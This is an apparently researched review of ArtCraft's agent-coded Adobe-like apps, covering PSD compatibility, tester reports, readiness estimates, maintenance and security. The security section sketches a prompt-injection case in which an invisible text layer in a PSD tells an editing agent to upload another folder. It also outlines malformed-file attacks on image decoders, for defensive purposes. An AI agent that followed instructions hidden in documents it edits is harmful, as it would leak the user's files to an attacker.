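The PhotoCraft page does not describe the 135 files or explain why one failed. If the agents had these files during development, they could have kept fixing failures until nearly all the files passed, so new files might fail more often. Even if the 135 were a random sample of the world's PSDs, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 25. A studio with thousands of old files would want a tighter estimate.

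### A test that would settle it

A better test would use files that ArtCraft's developers had not seen, made by many people in many versions of Photoshop. The tester would remove the flattened picture from each file or replace it with a blank one, so that PhotoCraft had to combine the layers itself. Photoshop and PhotoCraft would then export each file in a lossless format, and a script would compare the two pictures pixel by pixel.

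The comparison should allow for a difference of one or two levels out of 255, because PhotoCraft uses the graphics chip to draw and different chips can round numbers differently. The tester should report how many pixels differ and by how much, not just whether a file passed. Even a difference in 1 percent of the pixels could matter, for example if the client's name is in the wrong font.

In the second half, the tester would make the same edits in both programs, such as lowering a layer's opacity, cropping the picture and correcting a word. The tester would then save PhotoCraft's version, open it in Photoshop and compare the pixels again. The tester would also check that masks and adjustment layers still worked and that text was still editable, and a file that had lost its editable text would fail even if it looked right.

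Scripts could run most of this overnight. The results would also be more useful to the agents than the round-trip score, because each mismatch would show which feature needs work.

### Text and print colours

Text is probably the hardest part of a PSD to reproduce. A PSD lists the fonts it uses but does not include them. If a font is missing from the computer, the program has to substitute another, and lines may break in different places because the letters have different widths. Even with the right font, a small difference in spacing or hyphenation can push a word onto the next line. A program can avoid showing these differences by displaying the pixels that Photoshop stored for the text layer, but once someone edits the words, it has to lay out the text itself.

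ArtCraft says PhotoCraft supports text, and a screenshot on its page shows a glow and an outline on text that remains editable. ArtCraft does not promise that paragraphs from Photoshop will keep their line breaks.

CMYK files store colours as amounts of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. The same amounts look different on newsprint and on glossy paper, so the file normally includes an ICC profile, which describes how a particular combination of press, ink and paper reproduces colour. Editing software needs the profile to show a reasonably accurate preview on a screen. It also has to combine the layers as ink values, because converting them to RGB first can change the result.

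ArtCraft claims support for CMYK, RGB, greyscale and Lab (a colour mode based on human vision) at 8, 16 and 32 bits. It also promises ICC colour management and soft proofing, which simulates a print on screen. These claims go well beyond PhotoshopAPI, whose makers list CMYK only as planned. Adobe's specification includes four other colour modes, including duotone, that ArtCraft doesn't mention on its page, though most designers rarely need them.

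### File support in the other apps

ArtCraft promises much more for some of the other six apps than for others. The table combines its published descriptions with details of DesignCraft 0.9.0 from *Download DesignCraft (free) for Windows, macOS, Linux and Web App* (Roques, 2026).

| App | Files that users of the Adobe program have | Stated support for opening | Stated support for saving or exporting |
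|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | PSD, PSB | PSD, PSB | PSD, PSB |
| VectorCraft | AI | SVG, PDF | Its own JSON format, SVG, PDF, PNG, JPEG, WebP |
| DesignCraft | INDD, IDML | INDD and IDML, with limits | PDF, PNG, EPUB, PowerPoint |
| PrintCraft | PDF | PDF | PDF |
| LightCraft | Raw photographs, Lightroom catalogues | Raw photographs | Not stated |
| FilmCraft | Premiere projects | No Premiere projects mentioned | Not stated |
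| EffectCraft | After Effects projects | No After Effects projects mentioned | Not stated |

PrintCraft's format is the easiest to support, because PDF is a published international standard that many programs already handle. ArtCraft's VectorCraft page does not mention Illustrator's AI file format. Illustrator normally saves a PDF copy of the artwork inside an AI file, so VectorCraft might be able to open that copy, but the copy lacks some of the information that makes the original easy to edit.

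LightCraft's main difficulty is turning a raw file into a picture. Most camera sensors record only red, green or blue at each point, so the software has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring points before it adjusts brightness and white balance. Two good programs can produce noticeably different pictures from the same raw file. Lightroom also stores edits as settings for Adobe's sliders, so another program would need to imitate how each slider behaves to reproduce them. In its launch list, ArtCraft names no cameras and does not promise to carry over Lightroom edits.

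Premiere and After Effects projects usually store references to video files rather than the footage itself, along with instructions for cutting, moving and altering it. Those instructions often rely on effects that other companies sell as add-ons. An imitation that read the cuts correctly would still display the film incorrectly if it lacked one of the effects used. ArtCraft does not claim in its launch list that FilmCraft or EffectCraft can open these projects. An editor could presumably start new work in either app with ordinary video files, but would have to finish old projects in Adobe's programs.

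DesignCraft's claim to import InDesign documents is the boldest after PhotoCraft's. Roques reports that it imports INDD, InDesign's own format, and IDML, a more open version that Adobe created for exchanging documents, both "subject to compatibility limitations". Roques also reports that line breaks on the screen match those in the PDFs DesignCraft exports, but a magazine imported from InDesign could still break its lines differently than it did in InDesign. Roques does not list INDD or IDML among the export formats, so a designer might be able to import a magazine and send a PDF to the printer, but not return an editable copy to a colleague who uses InDesign.

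## What testers found

Most people who described trying the Crafting Apps in October 2026 edited a picture in PhotoCraft for a few minutes and judged how much it felt like Photoshop. PhotoCraft did well by that standard. Testers who attempted professional work or tried the other apps found more to complain about.

### A new head for the Mona Lisa

Pearl tested only PhotoCraft, the one app Pearl felt skilled enough to try quickly. Pearl gave the Mona Lisa the head of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model wrote the program.

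Pearl drew around Amodei's head with the lasso, a freehand selection tool, and feathered the selection so that its edge would fade gradually and blend in. Pearl then pasted the head onto the painting, fitted it over the original face with Free Transform, and adjusted the brightness and colour to match. The edit took about a minute and is a fair sample of what casual users do in Photoshop.

Free Transform caused the only trouble. In Photoshop, this command puts a frame with handles around the selected part of the picture. The user drags the handles to resize or rotate that part, then presses Enter to keep the change or Escape to cancel it. In PhotoCraft, Pearl couldn't exit Free Transform at first. Then the change undid itself. The command worked after a few more tries, but Pearl couldn't tell why.

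This is a small annoyance for someone making one joke picture, but a retoucher who uses Free Transform dozens of times a day would find it much harder to tolerate, especially if the program sometimes discarded a careful adjustment.

A coding agent's own tests could also easily miss this fault. If the agent tests with typed commands, a command to shrink a layer to 80 percent may go straight to the code that does the shrinking. The agent never drags a handle or presses Escape, so the test can pass even if a person who does those things gets stuck. This is a guess about the cause, but other testers' complaints fit it too.

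Pearl's overall impression was that PhotoCraft "feels like using glitchy, but real, Photoshop", and the article mentions many complaints from other users.

### Two trials on Linux

Tedium's Ernie Smith ran the apps on Linux from AppImages, which are single files that run a program without installation. The apps were fast and took up tens of megabytes, rather than the hundreds Smith would have expected. They detected his computer's separate graphics chip straight away, and he was editing a picture within a couple of minutes.

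Smith found the details worse, with rough colour pickers and secondary menus. DesignCraft didn't detect his fonts until he installed an update that had come out a few minutes earlier. PhotoCraft let him set a colour by typing its hex code, a six-character code that specifies an exact screen colour, but DesignCraft did not. Designers normally type or paste these codes to match a client's exact colours, so this is a real gap in a page layout program, although an easy one to fill.

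Smith could still imagine using the tools to make a zine, a small self-published magazine. Flaws matter less in a zine because the person who makes it usually also decides how it should look and whether it is good enough to print.

The second Linux trial involved a more difficult file. *Kostenloses Photoshop für Linux?* (lmd, 2026), published on 16 October on the German blog Rund um Linux, describes a first short test of PhotoCraft. All the tools were usable, and PhotoCraft easily opened a PSD with many layers and effects that came from a Windows computer. GIMP displayed a warning that it lacked several of the functions and opened the same file without the effects, so the picture looked completely different.

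Photoshop stores effects such as shadows, glows and outlines as settings on a layer and redraws them whenever the layer changes. GIMP evidently tried to rebuild the picture from its layers and left out the parts it couldn't draw. PhotoCraft may have drawn the effects correctly, and ArtCraft claims the program has a full set of them. But PhotoCraft could also have been showing the flattened picture that Photoshop normally saves in the file. Hiding a layer would be a quick way to check, because a program that only displays the flattened picture cannot remove a layer from it.

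If PhotoCraft did draw the effects itself, this is the best result any tester has reported for it, since old client files are a large part of why designers stay with Adobe. However, the result comes from only one file. lmd thought the apps lacked many functions and could not yet match the commercial programs, but were by no means useless.

### A thirty-year user and a review of the whole suite

*ArtCraft—the Adobe and Microsoft Killer?* (McHenry's Lair, 2026) reports on trials of version 0.7.0 of PhotoCraft, FilmCraft and PdfCraft (first called PrintCraft). The blogger has used Photoshop semi-professionally for nearly 30 years and says it is one of the few programs still tying them to Windows. They spent the most time on PhotoCraft and describe the result as a first impression, not a systematic check of every tool.

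The author found PhotoCraft surprisingly familiar but far behind the current Photoshop. Its functions were closer to those of Photoshop 2020, which Adobe released in November 2019. Professionals already used that version for nearly every kind of retouching and compositing, although it lacked Generative Fill, the AI feature that adds objects to a picture from a written description. The comparison applies only to functions, because Photoshop 2020 had benefited from three decades of bug fixes and PhotoCraft from only a few weeks. The author concluded that the project was impressive but "not yet an Adobe killer".

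Popular AI tested the whole suite and published its findings on 13 October. It concluded that the apps could not yet replace Creative Cloud "for most professional users". The reviewers confirmed that many features worked, including layers, masks, filters, video timelines and PDF operations, and they found PhotoCraft already useful for basic and moderate editing. They also encountered lag and missing features, and some tasks that seemed to work in a simple demonstration went wrong when they tested them further.

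Testers rated VectorCraft among the strongest apps and thought it good enough for ordinary drawing, provided that the user can deliver the work as an SVG, a PDF or another open format. That would include a website logo, for example, but not a job where the client wants an Illustrator file that another designer can keep editing. Testers also found that PdfCraft could do useful everyday tasks.

EffectCraft and DesignCraft did worst. Both offer many commands that Adobe's customers would recognise, but the reviewers found that they still failed at core professional tasks. Smith had similar trouble with fonts and colours in an earlier version of DesignCraft.

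The review names no author, so the testers' experience with each Adobe program is unclear. They reported that their results broadly agreed with ArtCraft's own estimates of how ready the apps were for professional use. This is weak confirmation because the testers had seen the estimates, which may have influenced them.

Joe Foley reached a similar verdict the same day in Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones*. The clones "have some big problems", according to the full headline, and Foley judged that ArtCraft wasn't ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. The apps were easy to get. Installing them required no account or personal details, and each took up at most about 50 megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for the Adobe original.

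The small size is helpful on an old laptop, but it is probably due partly to missing features. Adobe's programs have decades of features and support old file types and hardware, and some of their tools come with large AI models. PhotoCraft's size would be more informative once it does everything that Photoshop does.

### Results by app

The table leaves out LightCraft, for which specific findings are hard to find. Aaron Nace installed it with PhotoCraft for PHLEARN, so at least one experienced user has tried it.

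| App | Task | Tester and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Pasting a face onto a painting | Pearl, 7 October | Took about a minute; erratic Free Transform |
| PhotoCraft | Simple editing | Tedium, 8 October | Fast, accepted hex codes; rough colour picker and menus |
| PhotoCraft | General use by a Photoshop veteran | McHenry's Lair, 12 October | Familiar; functions like those of Photoshop 2020 |
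| PhotoCraft | Basic and moderate editing | Popular AI, 13 October | Useful |
| PhotoCraft | Exchanging complex PSDs with Photoshop | Popular AI, 13 October | Unreliable |
| PhotoCraft | Opening a PSD with many layers and effects | lmd, 16 October | No trouble |
| VectorCraft | Ordinary drawing | Popular AI, 13 October | Good enough, with open file formats |
| DesignCraft | Using installed fonts | Tedium, 8 October | Failed until an update |
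| DesignCraft | Setting a colour by hex code | Tedium, 8 October | Not possible |
| DesignCraft | Professional page layout | Popular AI, 13 October | Core work broke down |
| EffectCraft | Professional motion graphics | Popular AI, 13 October | Core work broke down |
| PdfCraft | Everyday PDF tasks | Popular AI, 13 October | Useful |
| FilmCraft | Replacing Premiere | Creative Bloq, 13 October | Not ready |

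PhotoCraft accounts for nearly half the rows, partly because more journalists know Photoshop than After Effects, which is why Pearl stuck to PhotoCraft. Image editors are also quick to test. A writer can change a picture in a minute and put the result in the article, whereas a fair test of a video editor needs footage, sound, a few hours of cutting and an export that plays properly elsewhere. lmd planned to try more of the apps but had little interest in FilmCraft.

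The evidence is thinnest for some of the most demanding programs. Only Popular AI reported how EffectCraft performed, and its finding was negative. McHenry's Lair tried FilmCraft but concentrated on PhotoCraft. There is almost no evidence of how well the software would serve a wedding photographer sorting 2,000 raw files or an editor cutting a documentary.

### Why small jobs go better than large ones

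The apps worked best when testers ran a few common commands on a new or simple file and looked at the result on screen. Agents are also best at checking this kind of work, since each command has a clear right answer. Testers had problems with controls that people handle directly, such as Free Transform and the colour pickers, and with work that took many steps or had to move to another program.

Long jobs would be less reliable even if every command worked nearly all the time. Suppose that each step in a job succeeds 98 percent of the time and that failures are independent. A five-step job would then succeed about 90 percent of the time, but a 50-step job only about 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and real faults tend to cluster in particular features. But the example shows how Pearl's report of a good minute and Popular AI's report of broken professional work could both accurately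 describe the same kind of software.

Popular AI's reviewers pointed out that a program can export a file successfully and the file can still fail in the next program. Looking at an exported PDF may therefore test very little, because the printer's software might still reject the file over a missing font.

The same reviewers also noted that a brush can draw and still feel terrible after long use. An illustrator who makes thousands of strokes a day needs the line to keep up with the pen and respond smoothly to pressure, which a journalist cannot judge by painting one squiggle with a mouse.

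### Better than GIMP, or worse than Photoshop

Testers also disagreed because they compared PhotoCraft with different programs. Pearl can't justify paying monthly for Photoshop to make children's birthday invitations twice a year, and relies instead on the free programs Photopea and GIMP. Pearl found PhotoCraft "a breath of fresh air" compared with those.

GIMP dates from 1996. It is powerful, and plenty of people do serious work with it, but its developers never set out to copy Photoshop, so many commands have different names or are in different places. Levels, for example, is in GIMP's Colors menu, but in Photoshop it is under Image > Adjustments. Each difference is trivial, but someone who learned Photoshop years ago and edits pictures twice a year will run into dozens of them and forget them before the next time. Pearl calls GIMP "notoriously convoluted".

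GIMP was also slow to adopt some Photoshop features. Its users couldn't change a filter's settings after applying it until version 3.0, released in March 2025, while Photoshop had allowed this since 2007. GIMP's support for PSD files has also improved in recent releases, so lmd's comparison might come out differently with another version of GIMP or another file.

An occasional user gains less by switching to PhotoCraft from Photopea than from GIMP. Photopea has looked and behaved much like Photoshop, with similar menus, since Ivan Kutskir launched it in 2013. It opens PSDs and runs in any modern web browser, including on Linux. The free version shows advertisements. Pearl considers Photopea fine for basic tasks.

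Unlike Photopea, PhotoCraft is open source, has no advertisements and runs as a native program, which should help with large pictures because browsers limit how much memory a page can use. Photopea has the advantage of 13 years of use, in which many people have found and reported its bugs. None of the testers seems to have done the same job in both programs to compare them. Pearl put a new face on the Mona Lisa in a minute with PhotoCraft, but that time is hard to interpret because someone who knows Photopea could perhaps do it just as fast.

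Creative Bloq compared the apps with a different set of free or cheap programs, including Affinity and DaVinci Resolve. Affinity, which Canva gives away, can do most of what people do in Photoshop and Illustrator. DaVinci Resolve is a professional video editor that recently added raw photo editing. ArtCraft's apps look much less impressive beside these programs than beside GIMP. For someone whose main objection to Adobe is the price, Affinity is probably the safer choice for now.

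A professional who already pays for Photoshop has a stricter test. The new program must do everything that this week's jobs need, and a single missing feature may rule it out. A program with nine-tenths of Photoshop's functions could therefore be useless to one designer and perfect for another. Unsurprisingly, the occasional user was the most enthusiastic tester, and the review aimed at Creative Cloud subscribers told most of them to wait.

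Many Linux users know Photoshop well but can't easily run it, so even an unreliable imitation gives them something new. Popular AI thought they had an unusually strong reason to try the apps. McHenry's Lair found the idea of PhotoCraft appealing, despite having seen many supposed Photoshop killers come and go, because its writer would probably have moved to Linux long ago if not for Photoshop and a few other programs.

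### Apps that changed between reviews

The testers also did not all use the same versions of the software. The article in McHenry's Lair came out on 12 October and covers PhotoCraft 0.7.0. A day later, Popular AI found PhotoCraft at 0.8.2, VectorCraft at 0.10.0 and EffectCraft at 0.9.2. Several of the other apps had received new releases on 12 October alone. Popular AI's reviewers warned that their verdict could soon be out of date.

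Smith's font problem shows how much the timing of a test can matter. If he had tested DesignCraft an hour later, he might never have known about the problem, and if he had finished an hour earlier, he would have reported that a page layout program couldn't find his fonts. Either report would have been accurate at the time. Pearl's trouble with Free Transform may have disappeared just as quickly, or a later release may have brought it back, since hurried changes can break things that used to work.

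Still, the changes between versions can't explain most of the disagreement, because later reviews weren't consistently kinder. Pearl's article, one of the earliest, was among the warmest. Popular AI was more critical six days later, and lmd was fairly positive three days after that. The headlines show no steady trend either. AppleInsider's *There's a vibe-coded Adobe Creative Suite clone, and it's pretty good* (2026) came out on 11 October, two days before Foley's piece about big problems. The testers' verdicts seem to have depended more on what they tried to do than on when they tried it.

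Some of the remaining differences in what testers found may come from their computers. Smith and lmd used Linux, and Paris (2026), in *One dev is recreating 7 Adobe apps with AI*, used a MacBook. Graphics drivers differ, so a fault on one machine may not appear on another. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same version on several computers with the same files.

### What nobody measured

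The testers mostly reported impressions, and none of them seems to have published measurements of speed, stability or colour. That is reasonable for a first look, but anyone who wants to earn a living with the apps will need more evidence.

**Crashes.** Testers can learn very little from a short trial about how often a program crashes. If crashes come at random and a tester sees none in an hour, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 minutes, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that PhotoCraft crashes less than once in a 40-hour working week, testers would have to use it for about 120 hours without a crash. Several people could share those hours, but nobody appears to have organised such a test.

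A test of crash recovery would be more useful to most designers than another list of working tools. Photoshop saves recovery data in the background every ten minutes by default, so users normally lose a few minutes' work in a crash. A tester could check PhotoCraft by editing a picture for half an hour, forcing the program to quit and seeing what remained.

**Speed on large files.** Smith called the apps fast and Popular AI called their performance uneven, but neither gave a time or a picture size. A program can be very quick with a small picture and almost unusable with a large one, which needs far more memory. A one-megapixel web picture with 8 bits per channel and transparency takes about 4 megabytes per full layer. A 50-megapixel photograph at 16 bits per channel takes about 400 megabytes per layer, so 20 full layers take 8 gigabytes, not counting anything the program stores for undo.

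A useful test would time the same operations in PhotoCraft and Photoshop on the same computer, with a small file and a very large one. For brushes, the tester would film the pen and screen at high speed to measure how far the line lags behind the pen, as drawing tablet reviewers sometimes do.

A tester who looks at one picture on one screen will notice only gross colour mistakes. If PhotoCraft showed all skin tones slightly too red, the tester might correct them by eye without realising the program was at fault, and the photograph would look too green outside PhotoCraft. Comparing exports from Photoshop and PhotoCraft side by side would reveal the error. Nobody seems to have sent a CMYK file from PhotoCraft to a commercial printer either. Colour mistakes cost the most there, because the customer may discover them only after paying for 5,000 brochures.

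Popular AI called exchanging PSD files unreliable, but no tester has described sending a set of edited files back to Photoshop and counting how many were intact.

A better trial would be simple to set up. A designer could redo last month's finished jobs in the Crafting Apps and record the time taken, the faults and the occasions when only Adobe's program would do. This would include dull tasks that short reviews leave out, such as renaming layers, making a client's fifth round of small changes and finding an old version of a file. A photographer could do the same with a wedding in LightCraft, and an editor with a short film in FilmCraft. Even a rough report on FilmCraft would add a good deal to what is known.

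## What is unfinished, and who will maintain it

Thomas predicted on Reddit that within a month the apps would do roughly 100 percent of what Adobe's programs do. That is hard to reconcile with his later admission on Hacker News that they were "not anywhere close to ready". He may have believed both, since he had just watched agents write seven programs and might well have expected them to finish in another month. But a designer who saw only the Reddit post could have cancelled an Adobe subscription because of it.

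Some people doubted the forecast from the start. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, tried LightCraft on 8 October and thought parity would take longer than a month, "maybe even a year."

The month ended in early November with the apps still far from matching Adobe's. The developers give PhotoCraft two scores. Feature breadth is the share of Photoshop's features that it has in some form, and readiness is roughly how much of their everyday work a professional could move to it.

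| Date | Feature breadth | Readiness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October | 60–70% | 25–35% | ArtCraft |
| 13 October | Not given | About 45% | Popular AI |
| Late November | About 76% | 46% | Neely |

Readiness rose by at least ten points in six days and then by about one point in six weeks. According to Popular AI, the developers revised the scoring after users began reporting faults, so some of the early rise may come from that change. The later figures still suggest that progress on the difficult part of the work had almost stopped. In mid-November, Thomas put parity at just over 60 percent, which is close to the average of 76 and 46, though that may be a coincidence.

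### The estimate in agent-hours

InfoQ reported in October that the project's roadmap estimated another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours to full parity and rated the software 45 percent ready for professional use. A document in PhotoCraft's repository gives that app the same 45 percent score, so the hours almost certainly cover PhotoCraft alone, not all seven apps. It is unclear who estimated the hours, or how. An agent may have done so, since agents built most of FilmCraft, according to that app's documentation.

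In DesignCraft's roadmap, ArtCraft estimated on 7 October that a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent would need about 170 hours, or one week, to finish the remaining work. Its estimate for PhotoCraft is 14 to 24 times as long, yet InDesign is also a large program with decades of features, and DesignCraft was one of the two apps that did worst in Popular AI's tests. If the 170-hour estimate was right, one agent could have finished DesignCraft by mid-October, but ArtCraft still listed it as in development in late November.

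One agent working nonstop would need about 96 to 171 days for PhotoCraft's 2,300 to 4,100 hours of work. Ten agents would need about 10 to 17 days, less than Thomas's month, if the work divides cleanly among them.

Suppose a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Ten agents would then take 18 to 32 days, which is 19 percent of the time one agent needs, instead of 10 percent. Even a hundred agents would take 10 to 19 days. The one-tenth figure is made up, but Carlini's agents ran into this problem when they all tried to fix the same bug in compiling Linux.

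The estimate also assumes that agents can find the faults by themselves. Faults such as an awkward brush or Pearl's trouble with Free Transform go unfixed until a person reports them, and even then the agent needs a way to reproduce them.

Human review could add more time. If a person needed ten minutes to check what an agent wrote in an hour, PhotoCraft's remaining work would take 380 to 680 hours to review, or about 10 to 17 weeks for one full-time reviewer. ArtCraft's rules avoid much of this delay. FilmCraft's agents ask a person only before they do one of the following:

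- use code under a licence that is not on an approved list
- spend money
- publish code or push it to the shared repository
- handle personal data
- run commands that could destroy the code's history
- act on a question that the project's written instructions don't settle

The agents decide everything else themselves. This keeps them running, but nobody is required to read the code before they build more on it.

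Money was probably not the obstacle. Carlini's sixteen agents cost just under $20,000 over two weeks, or about $3.70 per agent-hour if all of them ran the whole time. At that rate, PhotoCraft's remaining hours would cost roughly $9,000 to $15,000. Even if the real rate were a few times higher, a company could afford the work, especially one whose volunteers bring their own Claude subscriptions. Shokunin Studio counted 165 volunteers on the largest project it followed. If that many had each run one agent for 25 hours, they would have covered even the upper estimate of the remaining hours.

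The estimate was probably much too low, and the agents probably also spent time on other work, since ArtCraft was adding other apps while PhotoCraft's readiness barely moved.

### What has come out since

By 21 November, the launcher that installs and updates the apps had reached version 0.19.2, and ArtCraft's home page, *Capable open source tools*, listed seventeen apps. The newest included AniCraft for 2D animation, FigCraft for designing the screens of websites and phone apps, and two tools for the surfaces of 3D models.

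All seven original apps now had installers, but ArtCraft had kept the labels it gave them at launch, so PhotoCraft was still called an early alpha. FilmCraft still had no browser version. In October its developers had said that they could build the code for the web but had not finished the web interface.

Two trials of LightCraft, eight weeks apart, give some idea of its progress. Downes could not import raw files from a Nikon camera and had to edit the JPEG copies. On 30 November, Brennan (2026) wrote in *Testing LightCraft* that the program's editing controls were very similar to Lightroom's, that exports were fast, and that a setting saves the edits to a separate file for each photograph. This is encouraging because Brennan is a fairly experienced Lightroom user. But Brennan and Downes may well have used different cameras, and it is unclear whether ArtCraft has fixed the problem with Nikon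 files.

PhotoCraft was also in regular use for at least one task. In *Teach Your Agents to Create Hero Images with PhotoCraft*, Eisele (2026), an IBM developer, explains how to have Bob, IBM's coding agent, make the pictures at the top of articles. Bob adds the lettering, arranges the layers and exports a PNG, and Eisele can still open the layered document and move a word. The task suits an early alpha because the layout is simple, Eisele sees every result before publishing it, and nobody has to open the file in Photoshop.

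But the layered copy is in PhotoCraft's own format, so Eisele will need a working version of PhotoCraft to edit these pictures in a few years.

### Opening a stranger's file

Tom's Hardware reported that Reddit commenters had warned about safety, and their concern was reasonable. Pearl also advised readers to be more careful about installing vibe-coded software than Pearl had been.

Image editors are exposed to attack because people use them to open files from strangers. If a PSD's header gives the picture's width as 1,000 pixels, the program sets aside memory for 1,000 pixels per row. An attacker can write a file in which one row is longer than that. A program that doesn't check the row's length copies all of it and overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may let the attacker run code on the victim's computer.

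In September 2023 Google patched a flaw of this kind in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs used to display WebP pictures, after attackers began exploiting it. Libwebp is written in C, which leaves such checks to the programmer. Kunal Ganglani's *PhotoCraft* (2026), a blog post about the app, describes image decoders as one of the most common sources of memory errors in C libraries.

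Rust checks the length of the row by default and stops the program if the row doesn't fit. The user may lose unsaved work, but the attacker gains nothing beyond the crash. ArtCraft says it wrote all seven apps entirely in Rust, which is an advantage over an older editor with a lot of C. The protection is incomplete because Rust lets programmers skip some checks in code marked "unsafe", and the graphics drivers the apps depend on are mostly written in other languages.

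Many attacks don't involve memory errors at all.

| Fault | What a hostile file could do | Does ordinary Rust prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of a block of memory | Run the attacker's code | Yes |
| Using memory that the program has already released | Run the attacker's code | Yes |
| Believing a false picture size | Use up the computer's memory | No |
| Looping for ever on malformed data | Freeze the program | No |
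| Trusting a file name stored in a document | Overwrite the user's other files | No |
| Passing hidden text to an AI agent | Give the agent false instructions | No |

The false picture size is easy to produce. A PSB header can declare a picture 300,000 pixels wide and 300,000 high. With four channels at 8 bits each, that picture would need 360 gigabytes of memory, though the file could be only a few kilobytes long. A well-written program sets a limit before allocating memory, but the compiler won't report an error if an agent leaves out the limit.

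Hidden text is a newer danger, which arises because ArtCraft lets agents operate the apps. If a designer asks an agent to correct the date in a client's PSD, someone could have added a text layer to the file, too small to see, with instructions to upload the contents of another folder. Agents sometimes follow such instructions because they receive the user's request and the document's text through the same channel. The risk is low for Eisele, who starts from a brand kit made by colleagues, and higher for a studio that lets an agent work through its incoming mail.

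### Checksums, signatures and updates

ArtCraft publishes SHA-256 checksums for PhotoCraft. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file changes. Users can detect a damaged download or a doctored copy from another website by calculating its checksum and comparing it with the published one. This does not protect them if an attacker takes over ArtCraft's GitHub account, because the attacker can replace both the installer and its checksum.

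A digital signature protects better against that. The developer signs the installer with a secret key, ideally kept away from the account that publishes the files, and Windows or macOS checks the signature before running the installer. A valid signature means that the key's holder approved this exact file. It is unclear whether ArtCraft signs its installers. Neither method tests the code, so a correctly signed installer with a matching checksum can still contain a serious flaw that one of ArtCraft's own agents wrote.

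A sandbox does more to limit the damage from such a flaw. On Linux, ArtCraft offers PhotoCraft as a Flatpak, a package that runs with restricted access to the rest of the computer. How much this helps depends on the permissions the developer requests, since some developers request access to the user's whole home folder. The browser version is also a sensible place to open a suspicious file, because browsers normally block web pages from accessing files the user hasn't chosen.

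ArtCraft recommends installing the apps through its launcher, which also keeps them up to date. Security fixes reach users quickly this way, but so would a bad release. Anyone who gained control of the launcher's releases could put code on every computer with the launcher installed.

That could be a lot of computers. By late November the company claimed about 1.7 million downloads a day, which Neely advises readers to treat as the founder's own figure. Updates could account for much of it. If 100,000 people had all seventeen apps and each app had a new release every day, the launchers alone would produce 1.7 million downloads a day. There are probably far fewer users than the figure suggests, but still enough to interest attackers.

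### How often AI-written code is insecure

Nobody seems to have published a security audit of the Crafting Apps, so the best available evidence comes from studies of other AI-written code. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave more than 100 AI models 80 short tasks in Java, JavaScript, Python or C#. Each was a piece of code with a gap that the model could fill safely or unsafely. Veracode's scanner found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but it was hardly any more secure.

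*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested something closer to ArtCraft's way of working. It gave coding agents 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects, then tested whether each feature worked and whether it was secure. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of the requests, but only 10.5 percent of the requests resulted in code that was also secure, so about five in six of its working features had a security hole. The study deliberately used features that human programmers had also got wrong the first time, so the rate of security holes should be lower for ordinary features.

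These percentages can't be applied directly to PhotoCraft, because both studies used models at least a year older than Claude Opus 5.5 and many of the flaws matter mainly for websites. The gap between working and secure code probably applies to PhotoCraft too. An agent that keeps going until its tests pass will fix what the tests cover, and a project rushing to reach feature parity mostly has tests of features.

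ArtCraft could also write security tests. One well-established method is fuzzing, in which a program makes millions of slightly damaged files and feeds them to the editor until one crashes it. Fuzzing suits agents well because a crash is unambiguous and comes with the file that caused it.

### Bug bounties and volunteers

Thomas has offered to pay people who find bugs. This is a good sign for such a young project, but it may bring in more reports than he can handle. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, announced the end of its bounty scheme after a flood of false reports, many of them written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and volunteers had to read all of them. ArtCraft could reduce the problem by paying only for reports that include a file or a list of steps that an agent can check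 automatically.

Code contributions have the same drawback. On 8 October, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how many people would help add the missing features. If ArtCraft is the large project that Shokunin Studio described, many people did contribute, and the difficulty now is checking what they send. At ten minutes each, 300 proposed changes a day would take 50 hours to review, which is full-time work for at least six people. A hostile contributor could also hide a back door among so many changes.

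The number of open issues (reported faults and requests) is hard to interpret in a project like this, because agents can file hundreds in a day and close them just as fast, whether or not they have fixed anything. More informative measures would be how long a fault stays open after a user reports it and how often it comes back in a later release.

Even routine updates take considerable work. ArtCraft offered about twenty downloads for version 0.5.0 of PhotoCraft, each for a different combination of operating system, processor and package type. If all seventeen apps had as many, updating them all would mean releasing about 340 files. A script can build them all, but a fault that appears only on Windows computers with ARM processors will go unnoticed until someone runs the app on one.

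### Code that no person may have read

Ganglani argues that maintenance is a bigger risk for PhotoCraft than its programming language, because AI-written code can be free of memory errors and still be too tangled for a person to extend safely. In a conventional project, somebody usually remembers why a strange piece of code is there, but if an agent wrote it overnight and nobody read it, the reason may be recorded only in a comment or not at all.

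Some of ArtCraft's design decisions should make maintenance easier. In each app, the menus, tools, typed commands and connection for AI agents all use a single list of commands, so a developer who repairs a command there repairs it for all of them. The repositories also contain a file of working rules for people and agents.

Other decisions make maintenance harder. The apps share little code, apart from the video and audio code from FilmCraft that EffectCraft uses. This lets agents work on one app without breaking another, but if several apps contain their own version of a faulty routine for reading fonts, somebody has to find and fix each one. ArtCraft also keeps its common development standards in a private repository, so anyone who took over the apps would lack some of the instructions that the agents followed when writing the code.

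### Leaving the upkeep to agents

The agents that wrote the code could also maintain it. An agent doesn't need to remember why a piece of code exists if it can reread the whole program in a few minutes, and it won't get bored fixing other people's bugs. ArtCraft's early releases partly support this, since an update fixed Smith's font problem in DesignCraft almost as soon as he ran into it.

Agents are also good at finding security flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 examine the code of the Firefox browser for two weeks. It found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Firefox is an old program that many experts had already searched for flaws, so an agent given the same task on PhotoCraft would probably find many more. ArtCraft could then have another agent fix them.

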